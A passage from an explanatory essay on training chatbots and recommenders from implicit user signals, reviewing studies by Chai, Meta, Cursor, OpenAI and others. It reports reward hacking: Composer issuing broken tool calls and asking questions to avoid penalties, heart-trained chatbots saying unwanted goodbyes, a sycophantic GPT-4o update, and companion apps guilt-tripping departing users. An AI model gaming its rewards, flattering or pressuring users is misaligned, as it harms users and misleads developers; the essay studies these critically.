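|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86% | 49% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What the problem was | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Telling the small model that something was wrong added about 10 points, and giving it the details added another 21. A silent exit is less informative than even the weakest of these complaints, because it doesn't establish that anything was wrong. If the woman had left after reading about bleach, the log wouldn't have shown why. Her six words show that the advice worried her, and they name the fibre.

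But these messages are about the answer, as nearly all such messages are. The nine kinds of dissatisfaction that Shi and colleagues look for include factual errors, missing detail and the wrong style, but not regret about the time spent. Suppose that after drying the rug she goes on asking about the history of carpets until one in the morning. Under Peng and colleagues' scheme, each relevant question would count in favour of the answer before it, and each answer might deserve that credit. She could still wish the next day that she had gone to bed at eleven, and she is unlikely to tell the chatbot.

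## What happens when models are trained to keep users from leaving

If the woman is still asking about carpets at one in the morning, a company that wants long conversations will count her evening as a success, and it can train its chatbot to produce more like it. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, was an early example.

### Early rewards for continued conversation

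*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a chatbot app that used a reward model trained to predict whether the user would reply to a message. Messages in the training data were labelled good if the user wrote back and bad if she didn't. The chatbot then drafted four answers for each reply, and the app sent the one the model scored highest. With 12 million labelled messages, this made conversations 51% longer than without a reward model.

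The company also tried a label based on a button that asks the chatbot for a different answer. A message counted as bad if the user pressed it. A 30-day test on new users compared the labels with having no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user replies | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
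| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Each figure in the last column has a margin of about 4.5 points. Avoiding requests for a different answer hardly lengthened conversations, but it did about twice as much to bring people back. Someone who presses the button for a different answer wants to keep talking but dislikes that particular answer, whereas people stop replying for many reasons. In another test, Irvine and colleagues made the chatbot one second slower without changing what it wrote, and conversations became 3% shorter.

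Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, examined how such rewards affect a chatbot's answers. They used 3.1 million messages people sent to BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. They trained several models to predict something about the user's next message and used each one to select from 20 draft answers. Crowdworkers then compared the selected answers with BlenderBot's usual ones. The second column gives the share of comparisons the selected answer won minus the share it lost.

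| What the model predicted | Preference over usual answers | Controversial answers | Unfriendly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (usual answers) | – | 17% | 9% |
| The user replies | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user replies with at least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| The user replies joyfully, with at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

Pang and colleagues found that choosing answers that would get a reply made a chatbot more argumentative but no more popular. The chatbot also asked for information in 47.5% of its answers, up from 32.5%. The researchers suggest that controversial answers may provoke people into writing back.

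The evidence for this is suggestive at best. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 answers per version. If so, controversial answers rose from 34 to 49, which is borderline statistically significant, and unfriendly ones rose from 18 to 25, which could easily be chance. The researchers also tested the answers on fixed conversation histories, so we don't know whether real users would have replied more often.

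### Predicting a reply within ten minutes

Meta later worked on the same problem at a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Most of the reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. The researchers also trained user-signal models, including one that predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes.

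For each answer, let s be 1 if the user wrote back in time and 0 if she didn't, and let p be the probability the model gave to a reply. The training loss is

loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

If the model predicts a reply with 80% probability, the loss is 0.22 when one arrives and 1.61 when none does. When 70% of users reply to a certain kind of answer, the average loss is lowest if the model predicts a reply with 70% probability. Training therefore teaches the model to predict how often people reply, whatever their reasons. A user who spends 15 minutes blotting her rug before coming back to say thank you is counted as having left.

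The researchers tried five user signals and kept two, replies and thumbs-ups, because these worked most reliably. In a small study, both mostly agreed with the preference model about which version was better. But Nie and colleagues decided that user-signal models were unsuitable as a direct reward, because they had found four biases in them:

- People often leave a clarifying question unrated and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model scored wordy answers above useful questions.
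- People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the model favoured flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative signals differs greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict the signal by recognising the use, without judging the answer.
- The scores depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

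The bias between uses is especially dangerous when the training signal is whether the user replies. Suppose people answer 80% of a chatbot's messages in romantic role-play and 40% in conversations about homework. The user chooses the topic, but the chatbot would score higher if it steered homework conversations towards flirting.

### Version 12

Before each release, the researchers checked how often the preference model scored the new version's answers above the old version's. This win rate is 50% when there is no change, and successful versions had scored between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% on conversations from Meta's internal testing.

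Version 12 of Meta's language model did poorly with users in a week-long randomised test. It raised engagement breadth, the average share of periods in which a user is active, by only 0.05%. It lowered engagement depth, the average amount of use among people who use the service at all, by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They have since kept the win rate below 65%.

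The win rate for version 12 came from the model of annotators' preferences, so version 12 was not an experiment in rewarding replies. Its failure shows that even a carefully built reward stops working when a model is optimized for it too strongly. Nie and colleagues had reason to expect worse from user signals, which are noisier, and they cite version 12 and the four biases to explain why they don't reward those signals directly.

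They use the signals to rank samples instead. A language model drafts several answers to each prompt, the reward models score them, and the best one joins the training data if its score is high enough. This is safer because ranking can only pick from answers that a model already writes. The protection wears off if the process is repeated, though. Suppose 1% of drafts contain some trick that gets replies, the ranking always picks a draft with the trick when there is one, and the next version copies the chosen drafts exactly. With four drafts per prompt, the share of answers with the trick becomes

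new share = 1 − (1 − old share)⁴

It grows from 1% to 3.9%, 14.9%, and then 47.4% over three rounds. This is a worst case. At Meta, replies were only one of several scores, and the researchers also watched for sudden changes in style, such as a surge in emojis around versions 11 and 12.

All these safeguards protect Meta from a bad predictor of engagement. None of them prevents engagement that users would rather avoid, because Meta still used breadth and depth to judge whether a version was an improvement. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of this was probably good for users. Over the same 15 versions, the chatbot went from refusing over 20% of users' harmless requests to refusing under 5%. But a week of usage data isn't enough to tell people who stayed because the chatbot had improved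 from people who found it harder to stop.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Another team at Meta rewarded a friendlier signal. In the Meta AI chatbot, users can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which about one message in a thousand receives. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and gave its score different weights alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on users, each with at least a million prompts. This is what happened per 100,000 messages:

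| Weight on hearts | Hearts | Messages containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 720 | – |
| 0.1 | 110 | 2,000 | −4% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 2,800 | −16% |

Users often give a heart to close a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training on hearts therefore produced more goodbyes, including unwanted ones. In one example, the user says hello and the chatbot replies that it was nice chatting. The chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with about half as many follow-up questions.

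The goodbyes were a conspicuous case of reward hacking, but they explain little of the rise in hearts. If each extra goodbye was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, the 2,080 extra goodbyes would account for about two of the 28 extra hearts. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone, which fits the finding that hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

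One reason for choosing hearts was that people who gave them were more likely to be using the chatbot one to two weeks after their first day. Those people chose to give hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that a chatbot that collects more hearts will bring more people back.

A reward for replies would instead have discouraged goodbyes, because users rarely answer them. Neither reward depends on whether the woman has got what she came for, so the reward for replies might lead the model to ask another question after the rug is clean, while the other might lead it to say goodbye before she has explained what she spilled.

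### Removing the occasion for a complaint

Complaints and corrections seem a sounder basis for training, because they are about the work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of programmers who use it. Cursor collects reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it again, as often as every five hours. In a randomised test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. (The new version also responded about 10% faster, which may have pleased some users by itself.)

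In the same training, Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties without writing better code. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format instructions it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Training therefore favoured broken calls on tasks where the model was likely to fail.

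A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a successful attempt earns +1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If the model has a 30% chance of success, an attempt is worth

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

A broken call scored higher on average than a real attempt whenever the attempt's chance of success was below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, worth −1, so that any attempt with some chance of success scores higher on average.

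Clarifying questions were harder to deal with because Cursor couldn't count all of them as failures. Programmers want to be asked when a request is ambiguous. But part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and when it asked a question, the user had no edit to reject. Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and without a correction it would have edited less and less. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change by monitoring how often the model edited code, and they adjusted the reward until the rate was stable.

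Without that monitoring, the numbers could have looked like progress. Suppose users give the model 70 easy tasks and 30 hard ones, and keep 95% of its edits on the easy tasks and 40% on the hard ones. The model then starts asking questions instead of making edits on 20 of the hard tasks.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Edits made | 100 | 80 |
| Edits kept | 78.5 | 70.5 |
| Share of edits kept | 78.5% | 88% |

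The share of edits that users keep has risen by almost ten percentage points, but users end up with fewer useful edits. An engineer who counted kept edits per task would see the decline.

A system can remove the occasion for a negative signal without removing its cause. The number of complaints per task is a product of three things:

complaints = attempts × failures per attempt × complaints per failure

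The number of complaints depends on the number of attempts, the failures per attempt and the complaints per failure. A company wants fewer failures per attempt, but training that rewards fewer complaints will reduce whichever of the three is easiest to reduce. Composer reduced attempts by asking questions. A chatbot can reduce complaints per failure by sounding so confident that users don't notice its mistakes. Similarly, a video service could halve its skips by making the skip button harder to find, without making viewers any happier with the videos.

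Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that tricks that work in a simulated test are less likely to fool real users, so each trick alerts developers to a problem. That is plausible for code, which either runs or doesn't and which its author will probably look at again, but less plausible for flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. By 27 April it had decided to withdraw the update. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the effects.

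The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Tests on a small share of users went well. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it.

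Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions of ChatGPT on users, and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

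As far as either account shows, OpenAI didn't train HH to bring people back. Return visits still shaped the product, because the company considered them later when it chose which version to release. That choice is a weak form of training, since it selects among whole models as Chai's app selected among draft answers.

The tests also failed to predict the public reaction. Many users complained immediately, and some posted examples of absurd praise. One possible reason is that people enjoy flattery in a single answer but tire of it after many. Another is that most people did like HH and only a minority complained in public. The second explanation has some support. When OpenAI went back to its March version, there was no comparable outcry, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered that version too sycophantic as well.

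OpenAI has a reasonable case for counting return visits. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) argues that ChatGPT should be judged by whether people leave having done what they came for, rather than by time spent or clicks. The company also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. For the woman with the rug, return visits are a better measure than the length of her conversation, because she can leave after one good answer and still count as satisfied if she comes back next month about another spill.

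The argument is weaker for daily visits. Someone who gets what she needs from a chatbot in two visits a month adds much less to a count of daily users than someone who comes every evening for reassurance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, under pressure from competitors, OpenAI set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. They also describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT with 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent visits are therefore poor evidence that someone is doing well, though the study doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the harm, since lonely people may use it more.

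### When the user says goodbye

Some users make their wish to leave explicit by saying goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

They then tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 1,200 conversations, 200 per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged the app's reply. They counted it as manipulative if, for example, it tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or ignored the goodbye. They judged 59% of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run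 by a public benefit corporation, had none.

The audit can't show whether training for engagement caused these replies. A company's instructions to the model or the personality of a particular character could also produce them. Chai, which had published its method for rewarding continued conversation two years earlier, had the lowest rate of the five.

The effect on users is clearer, because De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye message. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's reply, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

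| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let her go | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Surprise that she is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A plea not to leave, because the chatbot needs her | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

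All five kinds of pressure led people to send more messages. Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, and found no significant role for enjoyment. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint about one more thing made people more curious but didn't make continuing seem more enjoyable.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written at least one more message. In 75.4% of them, the user repeated that they were leaving. A label like Meta's counts any reply within ten minutes in favour of the message that provoked it, even if the reply is "I said I'm going". A chatbot trained on that label would learn to pressure people who had told it twice that they wanted to stop.

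A company might hope that users would punish such behaviour by quitting the app. To test this, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange from an imaginary app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale of 100. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the refusal to let the user go and 70 after the plea. After the hint it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. So the tactic that kept people longest had no detectable cost, and a company that relied on users' later departures to correct its chatbot would probably keep it. (These people read a single exchange. Someone who got the same hint every night might be less patient.)

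### Ratings and regret

The woman can also approve of an answer and regret it later. Suppose she has fallen out with her sister over the rug and asks the chatbot to write an angry message. She gives the message a thumbs-up and sends it, but the next morning she wishes she hadn't sent it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to assess whether conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand.

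To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average when the transcript showed that a user had actually acted against their values or made a judgement that wasn't their own. Many of these users expressed regret. Some had sent a message the chatbot drafted for them and wrote afterwards that it didn't sound like them.

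This is what we would expect if people rate an answer before they know its consequences, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers identified regret partly from what users wrote in the conversation, and someone who comes back to complain will naturally give a thumbs-down, so the lower approval for regretted conversations is weaker evidence than the higher approval for risky ones. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

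Conversations in which users came to believe something false, and sometimes acted on it, also got more thumbs-ups than average. Most of these users still held the false belief at the end of the transcript, so even a survey the next morning might have recorded them as satisfied.

Even when people feel regret, the company rarely finds out. Suppose 100 people give a thumbs-up to a message the chatbot wrote for them, 20 later regret sending it, and two of those go back and change their rating. The company's data then contains 98 approvals, including 18 from people who would now withdraw theirs.

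Training on such data doesn't have to reproduce the whole bias. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations designed to prompt a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude then drafted 32 answers to each, and the reward model chose among them. The chosen answers took over the user's judgement about as often as the drafts did, so the reward model selected neither for such answers, which users appeared to like, nor against them.

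## How to weigh these signals in training

A company that wants to learn from the woman's evening has a swipe, an unfinished film and a chat she left without comment. On another evening it might also have a thumbs-down. To combine these signals, the company has to decide how much weight to give each kind.

### Weighting acts by their reliability

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common scale, which they developed for robots. They treat whatever a person does in response to a robot as a choice from a set of options, and one option is often to do nothing. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so she probably preferred a stationary robot to whatever was coming next. In their model, the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its value:

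P(choice) = e^(β × value of the choice) / (sum of e^(β × value) over all the options)

The number β measures how closely her choices follow value. (It is unrelated to the β of present bias.) If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she always takes the best option. Each kind of act can have its own β, because people take more care over some acts than others.

Suppose an item is worth either 1 unit more to her than the alternative or 1 unit less, and we don't know which. With invented values of β for a swipe and for a considered exit, such as cancelling a course after a week's thought, the formula gives these figures:

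| Act | β | Chance that she leaves if the item is worse | Chance that she leaves if it is better | Effect on the odds that it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swipe | 0.5 | 62% | 38% | × 1.65 |
| Considered exit | 3 | 95% | 5% | × 20.1 |

The last column is always e^β. Jeon and colleagues multiply the evidence from separate acts if the acts are independent, but swipes in one sitting rarely are. Six independent swipes multiply the odds that the item is worse than the alternative by e^(6 × 0.5) = e³, as much as one considered exit. If the odds started even, either would make us 95% sure that the item is worse. Staying is evidence in the other direction, so a swipe and a completed view of the same item cancel out.

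The options a user turns down are also evidence of what she values. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it or tell it what to do. Likewise, a viewer who swipes past a video when she could have pressed "not interested" probably objects to it only mildly, if at all.

### Where the weights come from

Swipes alone aren't enough to estimate β (how carefully a viewer chooses), because the choice depends only on the product of β and value. A viewer choosing carelessly about something important can swipe as often as one choosing carefully about something trivial.

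Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) got round this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* by giving people a known goal and measuring how closely their choices followed it. Most of their tests used simulated people in small grid worlds, where the colours of the squares determined the reward. The software had to infer each colour's value from routes the person demonstrated, choices between two routes, or the points at which the person stopped a robot. When the simulated people chose erratically, estimating β for each kind of feedback gave much better results than assuming a β of 1, and results nearly as good as knowing the true value.

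They also found that setting β too high is worse than setting it too low. Suppose an engineer gives swipes a weight of 3, which is correct for considered exits, when the correct weight for swipes is 0.5. After two swipes, she calculates odds of e⁶, or about 400 to 1, that the item is worse than the alternative. The correct odds are e¹, less than 3 to 1. If she instead gives considered exits a weight of 0.5, she needs six of them to become as confident as she should have been after one. She learns slowly, but each exit still moves her estimate in the right direction.

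Ghosal and colleagues also tested their method on real people, but only seven. Fitting β helped when people had to steer through a slippery grid world themselves, but made little difference when they only compared two routes, which they found easy. The researchers acknowledge that finding a good β outside the laboratory is still an open problem, since nobody can tell people at home what to want. Their simulated stops were also better informed than most exits, because the simulated person saw the robot's whole planned route before choosing where to stop it, whereas someone who turns off a film hasn't seen the rest.

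A company could estimate a signal's weight by asking users about a random sample of the items they saw, whether or not they skipped them. If people swiped past 60% of the videos they later called a waste of time and 40% of those they called worthwhile, a swipe would multiply the odds that a video was a waste of time by 1.5, and its weight would be the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.4. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the framework of Jeon and colleagues to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections. The six do not include silent exits, whose weight is hardest to guess and for which a survey would help most.

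### When more data makes the estimate worse

Weights of this kind allow for random error but not for a steady bias. Suppose films with slow openings are worth +1 to a viewer on reflection, but feel like −1 when she decides whether to keep watching. With β = 0.5, she leaves 62% of them. An engineer who has the right β but doesn't know about the bias sees 6 exits in the first ten films and calculates odds of about 3 to 1 that such films are worse for her than the alternative. After a hundred films and 62 exits, the calculation gives

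e^(0.5 × (62 − 38)) = e¹² ≈ 163,000 to 1

The engineer was wrong after ten films and is now nearly certain of the same wrong conclusion. Comparing each exit with the viewer's usual exit rate helps with a general habit of skipping, but it wouldn't help here, because a bias against slow openings produces the same exits as a dislike of slow films.

Pooling data from many users doesn't solve the problem either. Lerman argues that quick, emotional reactions vary less from person to person than considered judgements do. If so, averaging over a million people will preserve the reactions they share and blur the judgements on which they differ.

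Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a lower β could limit the damage from several biases. For simulated people who cared too little about later rewards, or who judged an experience mainly by its most intense moment, fitting β improved the estimates, but they were often still much less accurate than estimates from a correct model of the bias. For people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, fitting β didn't help. An engineer who gives a biased signal less weight will be less confident in it, but she still won't know in which direction it is wrong.

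### Putting the bias into the model

An engineer who knows what kind of bias to expect can estimate it together with the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model that treats choices as noisy but unbiased can predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

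One program infers an imaginary person's tastes, beliefs and impatience from the route they walk through a small town to a place to eat. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. Alice sets off for the café by that route but goes into the doughnut shop when she reaches it. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café. The program calculates how likely the observed walk would be under many combinations of tastes, beliefs and degrees of impatience, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how probable each combination is. Beth's detour is hard to explain unless she prefers the café and expects to be tempted by the doughnuts, or wrongly believes that a noodle shop on her way is open.

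In one test, the person ate doughnuts on two trips out of three. A model without temptation infers that they prefer doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The version with temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, which is barely better than even, as it should be with only three trips. The researchers also asked 120 people to explain walks like Alice's and Beth's, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The participants rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it as the most plausible explanations.

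The detour is informative because it inconveniences Beth and has no obvious purpose except to keep her away from the doughnuts. The time limits people set on their own phones are informative for the same reason.

### What behaviour can't settle

Adding a bias to the model raises the question of how anyone knows that it is a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour can't answer it. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, which specifies what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

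p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner (a way of turning wants into actions) would produce that behaviour from those wants. A viewer who leaves slow films may dislike them and choose perfectly, love them and always do the opposite of what she wants, or want nothing and leave by reflex. All three descriptions fit her record exactly, and would still fit if the company observed her forever in every possible situation.

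Most scientists would reject the last two as absurd and look for the simplest reasonable explanation. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity doesn't exclude the absurd ones. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. "She wants to do whatever she does, and does it" adds almost nothing to a record of her behaviour, so in any reasonable programming language it is among the shortest descriptions there are. Reversing both her wants and her planner adds very little length as well. A realistic account, with particular tastes and particular weaknesses, needs many more details. (This last step is an informal argument, since nobody has written such an account down and measured it.)

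People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake, and call these normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues make one when they classify impatience as a bias and a liking for vegetables as a preference. The assumption is sensible, but they didn't get it from observing which restaurants people walk to.

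A company therefore can't find out whether its users want what they watch just by collecting a larger log. It also needs an assumption from outside the log, and it should choose one that users could recognise and dispute, such as "people mean it when they press 'see less often'" or "people know the next morning whether an evening was well spent." Pressing a button or answering a survey is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too, and it helps only because we have decided to trust it more than a swipe.

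### Anchoring behaviour to a deliberate act

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) built a measure on one such assumption, that users never press "See less often" on a notification they value. They tried the measure on millions of Twitter users, who received notifications about tweets and could press the button on any they saw in the app. They call the button an anchor because it determines how they interpret all the other acts.

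A simplified version of the calculation shows how. Suppose users value half of all notifications and press the button on 1% of them. Since they press it only on notifications they don't value, they must press it on 2% of those. If users respond to a notification in some way, B, and its value alone determines whether they press the button, then

P(valued, given B) = 1 − (share of B notifications with a press) / 2%

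If people press the button on only 0.4% of the notifications whose tweets they spend a while reading, the formula gives an 80% chance that they valued such a notification.

Now suppose people press the button on 3% of the notifications they click. The formula gives −50%, which is impossible. Something like this happened on Twitter. When Milli and colleagues treated the acts as independent, the calculation gave negative probabilities for almost all of them. They worked out that users often click a notification to see what it is before asking for fewer like it. Once they had allowed for that link, the results looked much more sensible:

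| What the user did | Probability that she valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Opted out of notifications | 0 |
| Clicked on it | 0.65 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | 0.77 |
| Followed a link in the tweet | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.93 |

The method replaces hand-chosen weights, and a company can repeat it as habits change, but the resulting weights still depend on assumptions. To find out how clicking relates to value, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If users had valued a fifth of the random ones, the same click rates would put a click at roughly 0.75.

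The figure for replies is harder to believe. Milli and colleagues note that people reply to tweets because they are angry, yet in their results a reply is strong evidence of value. The anchor can't correct this if angry people reply without pressing "See less often". The researchers checked whether the order of the acts seemed reasonable, but they didn't compare the results with what users said they valued, a further test they list.

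The simplified formula would badly overestimate how often users value the videos they quickly swipe past, because someone who leaves a video after one second has little time to press a button on it. If users press the button on only 0.2% of these videos, the formula implies that they valued 90% of them. An anchor works only if people are about as likely to use it after each kind of act, or if the engineer knows how much the likelihood differs. A survey sent to a random sample of users avoids this problem because the company decides whom to ask.

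### Asking people

According to Cunningham and colleagues, five of the seven platforms at their workshop already surveyed users about single items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Since few people see a survey, the platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported that such predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with the real answers.

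A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in the answers. If the scores follow a bell curve, the tenth of items with the highest predictions would average 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for perfect predictions. Such predictions are useful to a service that ranks billions of items, but they are very weak evidence of whether the woman was glad she watched one particular video.

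The wording of a survey question also matters. Workshop participants had found large differences between asking people whether they like a post and asking whether it is good for the world. Most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has offered options from "not good" through three grades of praise to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues add that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a change it already wanted. A survey is better evidence if the company chose the question before seeing which content the answers favour.

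Training on deliberate complaints can improve users' survey answers even though such complaints are rare. In a Facebook analysis from 2022, users gave negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions to rank posts. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content became 8% to 10% less common. Clicking the X takes about as little effort as a swipe, but its only purpose is to remove the post.

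Tests of such changes need to run for a long time. Facebook once removed several measures of quality, including penalties for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were slightly more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. A company relying on a typical test of one or two weeks would have removed the quality measures for everyone.

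### Recommending what people say they ideally want

The most direct test of using stated preferences is an experiment by Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They showed 898 people posts about 52 news articles and asked how much they "actually" wanted to read each one and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train two recommenders, one for each kind of preference. Both recommenders were given which of 42 articles a new reader was inclined to read now or save for later, and each picked one of the remaining ten for her.

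In the main study, 6,488 new people received either an article picked by one of the two recommenders or a random one. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the recommenders would have picked different articles. People answered on seven-point scales, except for the choice to read.

| Outcome | Article chosen for actual preferences | Article chosen for ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
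| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A company that counted turning down the article as dissatisfaction would have kept the recommender that left readers feeling worse off. The researchers had everyone read the recommended article, even those who had declined it, so the ratings don't come only from people who had chosen it. In ordinary browsing, though, people who decline an article don't read it, so they can't benefit from it. Reassuringly, the results didn't depend on whether people had chosen to read.

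It is less clear that the ratings measure what was good for the readers. The recommender trained on ideals favoured personal finance tips, and the other favoured a paternity scandal. Someone who would like to be the sort of person who reads about pensions may, for that reason, say both that she ideally wants to read about them and that doing so left her better off. She may also want to impress the researchers. People said they would pay about 19% more per month for the recommender that followed their ideals, but nobody had to pay. Answers about one's own values can also shift for trivial reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which changing the order of the questions changed the answers.

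The word "ideally" adds another problem, because it can lead people to forget that they are tired. A reflective preference takes the circumstances into account. The woman might ideally want to read about pensions and still, after calm thought, endorse watching something silly at ten in the evening. If a service gave her pension advice every night because of her stated ideals, she would probably leave, and that would be a considered judgement.

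The experiment is good evidence that clicks and stated ideals favour different content, and that people notice and appreciate a recommender that follows their ideals. It is weaker evidence that they would be better off with a month of such recommendations. A company could find out by letting readers choose each Sunday which recommender they will get for the week, and checking whether they keep choosing the one that follows their ideals. If readers give it up after three weeks, the company should give those ideals somewhat less weight.

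### Alarm, filter or reward

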